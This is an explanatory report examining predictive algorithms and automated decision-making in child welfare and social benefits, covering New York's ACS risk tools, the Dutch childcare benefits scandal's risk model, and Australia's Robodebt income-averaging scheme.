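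Danish researchers developed a separate algorithm to help caseworkers assess reports about children. Therese Moreau Hansen, Roberta Sinatra and Vedran Sekara audited it in *Failing Our Youngest* (2024) and advised against using it. They found that its training data included information that revealed the outcome it was meant to predict, which makes a model look more accurate in tests than it will be in practice. They also found that the algorithm gave inconsistent scores, treated children differently because of their age and predicted an outcome that was a poor proxy for maltreatment.

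Japan's Children and Families Agency built a system to advise on whether to take a child into temporary custody. It was trained on about 5,000 past cases and cost roughly 1 billion yen. The Yomiuri Shimbun reported in 2025 that the agency had shelved the system after officials tried it on 100 cases and judged about 60 percent of its scores to be wrong. The agency was right to test it before giving it to child welfare offices.

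### New York City's six tools

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) started using prediction with one model in 2018 and now has six tools, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). In the table, a "confirmed report" is one that investigators substantiated.

| Tool | First used | What it predicts | How ACS uses it |
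|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol | May 2018 | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse within 24 months | To choose investigations for internal review |
| Prevention Score Card | September 2021 | A confirmed report within 24 months of starting services | To compare service providers fairly |
| Housing Prioritization | April 2023 | An application for homeless shelter by an eligible family within 12 months | To help allocate 100 housing vouchers |
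| Caseloads Projection | July 2024 | The number of open investigations in each borough | To decide where to send staff |
| Service Utilization Model | January 2025 | A confirmed report within 24 months of services ending | To find low-risk families who have spent a long time in services |
| Family Team Conference Model | February 2025 | A confirmed report within 24 months, predicted about 100 days into services | To assign specialists to planning meetings |

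Defector's *New York’s Use of AI for Family Policing Summarizes the Last 30*, an essay strongly critical of ACS, overstates the case by calling all six tools a suite of surveillance. The caseload tool forecasts staffing needs and does not score families. The housing model does score families, but one it wrongly flags may be offered help with rent, so its more serious error is to miss a family that needs help.

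The first model is the most contentious. ACS says it predicts "severe harm", but it predicts another official finding of physical or sexual abuse. *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services in New York* (Weiner and Chor, 2019) describes an early version based on about 200,000 children in investigations that ended in 2013 or 2014. In the data, 5.7 percent of children later had such a finding. At one possible cut-off, the model flagged half of these children and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 children, it would correctly flag 285 and wrongly flag about 1,130, so about 80 percent of its flags would be false positives.

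According to the internal audit obtained by The Markup, predictions about hundreds of cases are more likely to be wrong than right. In the same audit, the model predicted past harm better than the criteria ACS had used before, such as whether the child was under one or a caretaker had abused drugs. ACS can review only about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, so it needs some way to choose them.

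The version that The Markup examined used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, a caretaker's mental health and the length in minutes of calls about the child. Parents have little control over most of these. Weiner and Chor's presentation also lists the child's race as a predictor. The later audit says the model does not explicitly use race, though variables such as geography may partly stand in for it.

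The audit found substantial variation between racial groups. ACS attributes this partly to real differences between the groups and partly to "some implicit and systemic biases" in its data. A spokesperson told The Markup that the agency checks whether the model performs similarly for every group and makes similar predictions for children with similar histories. These checks are useful, but they can't show whether the histories themselves are fair. Past reports raise a family's score, and people report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of White families, a figure that isn't adjusted for differences in risk.

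ACS also cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Weiner and Chor list two goals: the model should affect all groups equally, and its error rates should be the same for each. Suppose that in each of two groups, the model flags half of the children who later have an abuse finding and wrongly flags 12 percent of the others. If 8 percent of children in the first group and 4 percent in the second later have an abuse finding, the model would flag about 150 of every 1,000 children in the first group and 135 in the second. Children in the first group would then be reviewed more often even though the error rates are equal, so ACS has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

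ACS argues that public oversight of the scores is unnecessary because they only determine which cases its own staff review. It doesn't show the scores to investigators or reviewers, and it says the reviewers look for gaps in required paperwork and practice. This is much safer than using scores to send an investigator to a family's home by default, because the family is already under investigation and a reviewer may even notice that a caseworker has treated the parents unfairly.

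A review can change what happens to the family. A senior specialist may call a meeting and direct the investigators to interview more relatives, contact other people who know the child or consult the agency's family court lawyers. The reviewers also know that cases are on their list because the model ranked them highly. A false positive can therefore lead to a more extensive investigation of a parent, and ACS does not tell the parent about the score.

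ACS has since retrained the model on investigations from 2012 to 2022. This makes it less dependent on old practices, but the later records come from years when ACS was already using the model. That creates the feedback problem that Allegheny's first two versions avoided. The effect may be small, because ACS reviews only about 6 percent of investigations.

ACS has not studied whether the extra reviews change how cases end, including whether children are removed. Its spokesperson said that designing an experiment to test this was not feasible. That is hard to accept, because Northampton County and the Colorado county both ran randomised trials of risk scores. ACS could also compare investigations that just made the list with those that just missed it, as Haim and Vaithianathan did with families on either side of a cut-off between risk bands. It would not have to withhold a review from any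 child it considered to be in the greatest danger.

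## How did the Dutch childcare benefits scandal come about, and what did the algorithm do in it?

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly demanded large sums back from tens of thousands of parents and treated many of them as fraudsters. The ruinous debts came from a rule that let officials reclaim all of a family's benefit over a small mistake, and judges upheld that rule for years. The administration's algorithm, which accounts of the scandal often blame, only chose which applications an official would check. The Dutch privacy regulator found that its use of applicants' citizenship was discriminatory.

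### A benefit paid first and checked later

Since 2005, the Dutch government has refunded part of what working and studying parents pay for registered childcare. High-income families get back a third of the cost and low-income families up to 96 percent, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The Benefits office, a division of the tax administration, pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement after the year ends. About 583,000 households receive the benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The office has to pay within eight weeks, before it can check the claim, which leaves the scheme open to abuse.

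The 2005 reform also made parents responsible for the information in their claims. Childcare providers had supplied it before, and some parents still left the paperwork to a provider or childminder. If the provider made a mistake, the office still held the parent responsible, according to the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025). The government set up this commission, usually called the Hamer commission after its chair, Mariëtte Hamer, to study affected families whose children had gone into care.

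The office could reclaim everything it had paid if the childcare contract lacked a signature or if the parent paid their own share of the cost late or incompletely. Because low-income parents received larger benefits, this rule created the largest debts for the parents least able to pay them. Suppose a year's childcare cost €12,000 and a low-income mother received 96 percent of it. If she paid €80 less than her own €480 share, the office could demand the full €11,520 back. A high earner with the same shortfall would have received only about €4,000 and could lose no more than that.

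A second rule made these debts harder to repay. If officials had marked a parent as a fraudster and the parent had to repay more than €3,000, the office automatically added a label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence". The same happened if the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year. Nobody checked whether the parent had intended anything. Parents with this label had to repay the whole sum at once. Amnesty International reports that the office used the €3,000 threshold purely to get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster. The label therefore depended on the size of the debt, which was larger for poorer families.

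### Political pressure, judges and group suspicion

From 2011, political choices pushed the Benefits office towards fighting fraud. Then the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash, became a national scandal. Parliament passed tougher fraud laws, which took effect in 2013 and 2014. The tax administration also had to show that its new fraud detection methods paid for themselves, so officials had a reason to recover as much money as possible, whether or not the parent had cheated.

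The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, could have stopped the full recoveries but often ruled for the tax administration. Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, reported that an advisory committee led by former minister Piet Hein Donner blamed this "zero tolerance" approach on both the political climate and the highest judges. The Council of State abandoned its strict reading of the law in October 2019. The law itself had not changed, so the tax administration and the judges could presumably have read it more leniently all along.

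In 2013, the tax administration also set up a team, known as CAF, to investigate organised fraud. The team concentrated on childcare businesses, which the administration thought were often central to such fraud. Once the team suspected a business, the parents who used it came under suspicion too.

Officials also searched for suspects by nationality. In 2014, after an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they retrieved data on all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. In another case that year they did the same for 363 Bulgarian applicants. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the standard form for requesting such searches included nationality by default. All 213 searches that officials ran between May 2018 and February 2019 returned it, whether or not officials wanted it. These were ordinary database searches that officials designed and ordered, separately from the risk model.

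### What the risk classification model did

The Benefits office began using its risk classification model in 2013. The model estimated how likely a new application, or a change to an existing one, was to be incorrect. The office's director said the aim was to catch mistakes before the office paid out, so that parents would not face large repayments later.

The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The resulting scorecard gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. Every month the office used the scorecard to give each application a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher it scored.

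"Incorrect" was a proxy outcome, because it meant whatever the office had classified as incorrect. If officials had counted a missing signature as an error, the model learned to flag families likely to leave one out. It could not distinguish parents who cheated from parents who found the form confusing.

Staff retrained the model from time to time with new examples, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight of the resulting scorecards, dated between March 2016 and April 2019, which show the points for each indicator. Judging by the records, the model was less autonomous than Amnesty International implies when it describes a self-learning algorithm that could change how it worked without anyone programming the change. Amnesty also calls the model a black box. It was one to parents and to the officials handling their files because the office did not show them the scorecard, although the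 mathematics would have allowed it.

One indicator was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. The tax administration said it had used this indicator since 2013, though the surviving records begin in March 2016. The May 2018 scorecard added 8 points for one answer, or for a missing or unknown answer, and subtracted 1 point for the other. The 8 points presumably went to applicants without Dutch citizenship, since the director confirmed that lacking it raised the score. The indicator could not produce a high score by itself. The model treated anyone with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, and it did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

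The office dropped the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed it no longer helped to predict errors. The tax administration said this was because better public information and a better application form had reduced mistakes. If that is right, the indicator may have reflected how hard foreign parents found the form, which would be a reason to improve the form rather than suspect the parents.

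Each month, the office sent the 100 applications with the highest scores to officials for a manual check. It could withhold the new payment during the check, and it usually asked the parent for documents. If the official was satisfied, the office paid the parent, including any arrears. If not, the official could label the application fraudulent, and the rules on recovery and intent could then apply.

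The official knew that the application had been among the highest-risk ones that month, but not why the model had picked it. Not knowing the reason weakened human review, because an official who couldn't see that citizenship had contributed to a score couldn't discount it. Because the rules treated small mistakes as grounds for recovering the whole benefit, a suspicious official could probably find something wrong in many files.

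Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not object to the office considering residence status, because a foreign parent must live lawfully in the Netherlands to receive the benefit. But citizenship is a poor measure of lawful residence. The model could have used a single indicator for everyone who met the residence conditions: Dutch citizens, EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality, and other foreigners with a valid permit. Because the office had this less intrusive option, the authority concluded that the office's use of citizenship was discriminatory.

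The authority did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. It saw no sign that the office had intended to separate people by race or ethnic origin, or should have foreseen that effect. Amnesty International argues that the model amounted to racial profiling, because nationality is part of ethnicity and the office assumed that some groups were more prone to fraud. The evidence for that assumption is stronger in the searches for Ghanaian and Bulgarian applicants than in the model, which distinguished only between Dutch and non-Dutch nationality. The cabinet later acknowledged institutional racism at the tax administration.

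### How many parents each route affected

The records do not divide the victims neatly by cause, and the same parent can belong to several rows of this table.

| Route | Numbers on record |
|---|---|
| Risk classification model | About 100 applications a month sent for checking; no count of parents harmed |
| Group fraud investigations | 232 families in a 2017 report by the National Ombudsman; perhaps 1,800 more parents in 22 other investigations |
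| Searches for a single nationality | 6,410 applicants in two cases in 2014; no count of parents harmed |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | Thousands of requests for payment plans |
| All routes together | 43,753 parents recognised as affected by the end of 2025 |

The figure of 1,800 comes from the Donner committee's final advice in 2020, which recommended examining the 22 investigations for bias, as Nextens reported. The total comes from the Dutch finance ministry's 2026 progress report on compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*.

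At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent officials at most 8,400 applications in the seven years from 2013 to 2019, and some of those checks must have found nothing wrong. This is a rough estimate because the office also said that in principle it checked every application scoring above 0.8. But unless the real number was several times higher, most of the affected parents came under suspicion in some other way. Amnesty International, whose report did much to make the model known abroad, calls it "a small but important" part of the scandal.

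A different model would also have failed to prevent the worst of the harm. If the office had picked applications at random, a parent could still have lost the whole benefit over a missing signature. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only amounts like the €80 in the earlier example, the biased selection would still have been unlawful, but few families would have gone into debt.

### What happened when parents objected

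Janet, a divorced mother in The Hague, had to repay €40,000 within two years. The Hamer commission recounts her story from a 2020 interview in the newspaper De Telegraaf. To contest such a debt, a parent first had to find out what the office thought was wrong. Parents who asked which information was false or which document was missing often got no answer, and the office consistently refused to explain its decisions.

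The model's secrecy does not explain why officials didn't tell parents the reasons for their decisions. If an official reclaimed a benefit because a signature was missing, the official could have said so in the letter. The parent could then have signed the contract or shown that it was already signed. The official could not have explained why the model had selected the file, but a parent needed that information mainly to prove discrimination, not to show that the claim was honest.

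Parents next had to get hold of the evidence. Those who obtained their files found passages blacked out. The problem persisted, and the Van Dam committee's review of the compensation scheme, *Minder beloven, meer doen* (2025), devoted part of its text to it. Parents who went to court without knowing the case against them faced judges who accepted the principle of full recovery. Some families spent years in these procedures, and some went bankrupt or lost their homes.

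The later compensation scheme gives a rough idea of how much difference a proper hearing makes. The recovery office, which the government set up to compensate parents, first assessed each applicant quickly and then more fully, with more time, more information and a chance for parents to tell their own story. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, by the end of 2025 the office had recognised about 14,740 parents as victims only at the second stage, a third of all recognised parents. This suggests how many victims an assessment from official records can miss, though the effect of the hearing can't be separated from that of the other new information.

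### Who exposed the scandal

People outside the tax administration noticed the pattern first. In 2016, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the administration was recording parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. Nextens reported that a nursery in Almere raised the alarm after half of its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin, lost their benefit. The National Ombudsman criticised the office's harsh treatment of parents in 2017. Reporting by Trouw and RTL Nieuws from the autumn of 2018 made the problem a national issue.

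Even with its legal powers, the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, struggled to get accurate answers from the tax administration. After a tip-off in 2017, it asked the administration about nationality. The administration replied that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, the director of the Benefits office admitted that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete. The office's system had held a second nationality for 1.4 million people in May 2018. An employee had also deleted the results of some nationality searches, citing privacy rules, so the regulator could not establish what officials had done with the results.

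The authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported three violations of privacy law. The office had kept the second nationality of Dutch citizens without needing it, used citizenship in the risk model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The authority judged the last two discriminatory. In a November 2021 decision, it fined the finance minister, who is legally responsible for the tax administration, €2.75 million, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine.

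Parliament's inquiries examined much more than the data. The first, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded in December 2020 that for years the parents had not stood a chance. It blamed the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax administration, according to Nextens. The government resigned in January 2021. A second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice"), reached a similar verdict on all three branches of the state in 2024. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, one member summarised a central finding, that the state had not distinguished small mistakes from deliberate fraud. Van Nispen (2024), presenting the second inquiry's report, called it painful that a system meant to support people had helped to ruin them.

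### Children who went into care

Janet became depressed because of her debt. Child protection workers removed her 13-year-old son, and she had no contact with him for four months. Her interview attracted little attention at first. The possible link between the scandal and child removals became a political issue only in September 2021, after a newspaper column about another mother.

Statistics Netherlands first counted 1,115 removed children of affected parents, then 1,675. Its most recent estimate in the Hamer commission's report is 2,090 between January 2015 and June 2022, or 3.1 percent of about 68,000 children. The justice ministry lists 3,532 children for whom a judge authorised a removal, including children who moved in with their other parent or a relative. The list has no dates, so some removals may have come before the family's trouble with the benefit. Neither figure includes formally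 voluntary placements, which some parents agreed to only because they expected a court order otherwise.

These figures show how often the two events happened to the same family, but not how many of the children would have stayed at home without the scandal, since families with money problems have more contact with child protection anyway.

Statistics Netherlands addressed that question in 2022 by comparing affected families with similar families outside the scandal. It found no sign that the scandal had led to more child protection measures among the affected families. This comparison is suited to estimating an average effect, but it depends on knowing which families were affected. At the end of 2022, the recovery office had completed full assessments for only about a third of those who had applied by then. An average can also fail to reveal a few hundred families for whom debt was the deciding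 factor in a child protection measure.

The Hamer commission, by contrast, concluded that in almost all the families it spoke to, the scandal had damaged home life so badly that a child was eventually removed. It held formal conversations with 35 children and 64 parents, consulted about 25 experts and studied case files. Before the debts, many of these families had lived quietly or kept their problems under control. The commission thought that stabilising the families' situations earlier would probably have prevented the removals.

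The commission's interviews give a convincing account of how debt can lead to a child being removed from home. A parent loses a job or falls ill from stress, the couple fights, and a child protection worker sees a chaotic home without asking what caused it. But the commission had no comparison group, and families who blamed the scandal may have been more willing to be interviewed. The commission asked Statistics Netherlands for data on families' circumstances before the scandal and in 2024, which might have helped test this account, but the agency refused.

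The government's reply to the commission, a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), cites an inspectorate study which found that the scandal played a role in the lead-up to a child protection measure for 17 of 20 families. The courts' study of case files found that money problems were never the only reason for removing a child. The Child Protection Board reported the same about the families it reviewed, but admitted that its staff had not asked enough about money.

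These findings are compatible with the commission's, because a court file may give depression as the reason for removing a child even if debt caused the depression. The courts' researchers acknowledged that their files could not show how a family's problems had arisen or in what order. The evidence therefore supports the claim that wrongful debts contributed to some removals, but nobody can say how many. It points to debt and the resulting stress, and these reviews do not give a risk score from the Benefits office as a reason for removing a child.

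Affected children can now read their files, discuss them with the agencies and add their own account. One told the commission that she had been seen as a problem child and wanted this corrected, but an added note leaves the original judgement in place. The families had also been promised a review of every removal, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that this would not happen for the time being. The programme interviewed Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck, whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from foster care.

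### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation, and the recovery office had assessed all but about 360 of them. Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000. The calculation adds material damages of 25 percent of the amount the parent lost, plus €500 for each half-year the problems lasted. The average award was about €40,400, and 1,864 parents received more than €90,000.

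Many cases remain open. The Ministerie van Financiën received 19,903 objections to the recovery office's decisions and settled 11,200 of them. Nearly half of those ended without a formal ruling, often because the parent and the office reached an agreement. Parents won fully or partly in 37 percent of the cases that got a ruling.

Parents whose losses exceeded the standard award can claim additional damages in two ways. They can tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which works out an amount, or list their losses on a government website, MijnHerstel. Both routes use the same principles, but parents can get an offer within a month through the website, while SGH takes three times as long. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four out of five parents still choose SGH. Many may prefer to talk to someone outside the state after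 what it did to them.

In September 2026, SGH was completing about 300 claims a month. It needed to complete at least 675 a month for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. In October, the state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, again told parliament that this target was at risk, in a letter published by 1848.nl as *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026). Two days later, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government was expected to miss it. Palmen estimated that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. The government has also proposed a law setting clearer steps and deadlines for the help parents get from their municipality (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

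Some parents again have to prove their case. In a March 2026 letter to the Tweede Kamer, Palmen explained that the standardised scheme for additional damages would not assume further harm to parents who had repaid less than €2,000 a year for only one or two years. Those parents must supply extra evidence that the scandal caused their losses, in some cases more than ten years after the office first demanded the money.

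## How did Australia's Robodebt scheme raise debts that people did not owe?

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, saying it had overpaid them social security benefits. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021). The automated system behind the demands became known as Robodebt. It took a person's pay over a long period, often a year, and assumed that they had earned it evenly. If the averaged income conflicted with the income they had declared, the government treated them as owing a debt unless they could prove otherwise.

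The Robodebt calculation was never lawful in Australia, and government lawyers had warned about it before the scheme began. In the Dutch scandal, by contrast, judges upheld the harsh recovery rules for years.

### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so someone who loses a job gets help immediately, whatever they earned earlier in the year. But the tax office had only the total that each employer reported for a period of employment, which was often given as the whole financial year. Robodebt divided this total equally among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

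Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, when she earns nothing. She declares all of this correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. The real benefit rules are more complicated, but suppose they cut the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. For each fortnight on benefit, the system then alleges an overpayment of:

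(A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.50 = A$450

Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The department could also add a 10 percent penalty, which it called a "recovery fee", raising the demand to A$6,435.

Someone who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming benefit for 13 fortnights would owe exactly A$5,850. Both people have the same annual pay, so any calculation based on that figure alone gives the same result for both. Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Under the same rule, a person on benefit who earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$50, but averaging assigns A$100 to each fortnight, which leads to no deduction.

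Before launching the scheme, the Department of Human Services had evidence that averaging was unreliable. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95 percent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the findings of a later public inquiry. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for that inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging works badly for anyone without steady full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year start at different times.

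Averaging can be correct and lawful. Staff had occasionally used it before Robodebt, usually when the recipient agreed that their pay had been regular. The recipient's confirmation was then the evidence, and averaging only saved some work.

### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

The inquiry was a Royal Commission, which can compel witnesses to testify, and it reported in July 2023. Its overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how the department checked for overpayments before Robodebt. The department compared tax records with benefit records, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year it picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer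 to supply detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The government expected the budget package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through these recoveries. Staff could not have reviewed that many files by the old method, so the savings depended on removing staff from the process. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files it used to review in a year.

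The plan also overestimated how much money there was to recover. The Royal Commission pointed out that staff had probably already found most of the money in their earlier reviews of the largest discrepancies.

The online system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Nobody had tested the screens on recipients before the launch. Even without these faults, the system would have sent the woman in the example a bill for A$5,850.

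### Proving that a debt was wrong

The first letter to a recipient gave an income figure and a period of employment, and told them to go online to confirm or correct the details. The system averaged the figure if they did not reply, and also if they confirmed it, without having warned them that it would. The woman in the example would probably have confirmed the A$26,000, because it was correct.

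To avoid the debt, she would have had to show when she earned the money, usually with payslips that could be five years old. At the start of the scheme, the department's website told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or refused to help, and some recipients were ashamed to tell a former boss that they had claimed benefits. The department had left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website.

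Many former recipients never saw the letter because the department sent it to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. In the department's 2015 pilots, about 60 percent of recipients did not respond, far more than assumed in the budget. The department therefore had good reason to expect it would raise most debts by averaging. By late January 2017 it had done so for 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those put through the online system.

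The department then recovered the money from people's current benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, or passed the debt to private collectors. Some people first heard of their debt from a collector. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). By July 2017, the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families believed the scheme had contributed.

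The department defended its letters by saying that about 80 percent of those sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the remaining 20 percent an error rate, but that figure understated the errors because the 80 percent included every averaged debt, whether or not the person owed it.

### Automation without AI

Robodebt matched two databases and did a division that a recipient could have checked with a calculator. It did not use AI or predict who was likely to cheat, so the case provides no evidence about whether predictive risk models are accurate or treat groups fairly.

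Robodebt provides strong evidence about the risk of automating a decision. Under the old method, staff had to spend time on each debt, which limited how many mistakes the department could make in a year. Automation removed that limit before anyone had established that the calculation was lawful.

But involving staff was not enough to prevent the harm. In the scheme's first year, before the online system existed, staff processed cases by hand and raised debts from averaged income when people did not reply. In early 2017, Tudge had the department restore a manual step before it calculated an averaged debt, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards. Human review can catch departures from the rules, but these staff were applying a rule that was itself wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised the problem with her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department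 in January 2017. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that the head did not engage with her concerns.

A more sophisticated model would probably have been unlawful too. It might have estimated more accurately when someone had worked, but the law required the person's actual fortnightly income, not an estimate. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. The department could have described averaging in one sentence, and many recipients would then have spotted the mistake at once.

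Some recipients had been overpaid, and matching tax and benefit records is still a sensible way to find files worth checking.

### Why winning an appeal did not stop the scheme

People who received a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department. Many could not tell from the department's papers what they were appealing against, but some appealed anyway and won. From 2016, tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned, so it could not prove a debt. According to Shorten, a minister in the government that later set up the Royal Commission, Terry Carney issued the first of five such decisions on 8 March 2017. Carney, a professor who had worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years, also held that recipients had no duty to produce payslips to avoid a debt.

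The department neither stopped averaging in response to these rulings nor appealed them to the tribunal's second tier. It recalculated the debt of each person who won, using other evidence as the tribunal directed, but continued to average everyone else's income. Carney told the Royal Commission that the department normally appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake, as The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reported, yet it never appealed a ruling that a Robodebt had no legal basis.

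An appeal would have been risky for the department because a second-tier ruling would have become public, whereas the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the lack of appeals "shielded" the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, from bad publicity. By not appealing when people won, the government kept hundreds of thousands of others from learning that they had the same case.

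The rulings did not always reach the people who should have acted on them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key 2017 decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The problem was partly organisational. The law required the head of Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but for years Human Services did not refer the important ones as it was supposed to.

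The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could also have stopped the scheme, but officials in both departments misled the Ombudsman's office during its 2017 investigation. The office's April 2017 report criticised the online system but concluded that the debts were accurate given the information available. It did not question whether averaging was lawful. Ministers then cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

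### The legal advice the government held

Lawyers advised the government on averaging at least five times. Only the second piece of advice supported averaging, and it cited no legislation or case law.

| Date | Who gave the advice | Advice on averaging | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers | It might not be consistent with the law | Left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet |
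| Early 2017 | A Social Services lawyer | It was open to the department "as a last resort" | Gave the advice to the Ombudsman |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a private law firm | The law did not permit it | Left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor | It could not prove the debt in a case then before the court | Recalculated that debt and sought further advice |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | It could not prove a debt without evidence of steady pay | Settled the next court case and stopped relying on averaging |

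The first warning reached ministers in a February 2015 briefing, which told Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison approved further work on the plan. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging, stated that no legislation was necessary, and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. The Royal Commission considered why officials might have wanted to avoid legislation. A bill would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and it would certainly have met opposition.

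The Royal Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently reversed within weeks. It rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had described this use of averaging as established practice.

### The court cases of 2019

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The department again avoided a ruling in Masterton's case, this time by recalculating the debt as zero. The Solicitor-General's advice made it much harder to keep avoiding a ruling. In November 2019 the government settled Amato's case and agreed to a court declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. The minister for government services announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averaged tax data alone.

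Other recipients started a class action on the day of the announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the main claim, for the return of the money. The government then promised to refund all debts based wholly or partly on averaging and to cancel any still unpaid. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024).

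The first settlement of the class action was for A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds. When the Federal Court of Australia approved it in June 2021, the judge called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". But he saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action received nothing, because the department had based their final debts on payslips, bank statements or other information they had supplied.

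### The Royal Commission and the second settlement

The Royal Commission uncovered much more than the court had seen. It obtained over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the fact that the scheme had no legal basis. It also found that there was very little fraud in the welfare system, although ministers had talked about fraud and honest mistakes as if they were much the same thing.

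The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions on social security, and that the benefits agency bring such decisions to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the agency generally pause recovery of a debt while someone disputes it. For automated decisions, it called for a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation and business rules that independent experts can examine. The proposals on tribunal decisions address the failure most directly, because recipients could already seek review, but the department ignored the results.

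The new documents also led two recipients to ask, in September 2024, to appeal against the 2021 class action settlement so that they could claim misfeasance in public office. This claim requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful, or recklessly ignored the possibility, and knew or did not care that it would probably cause harm. The government settled before the appeal was heard. In September 2025, Attorney-General Rowland announced a further A$475 million in compensation, the largest class action settlement in Australian history (*Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*).

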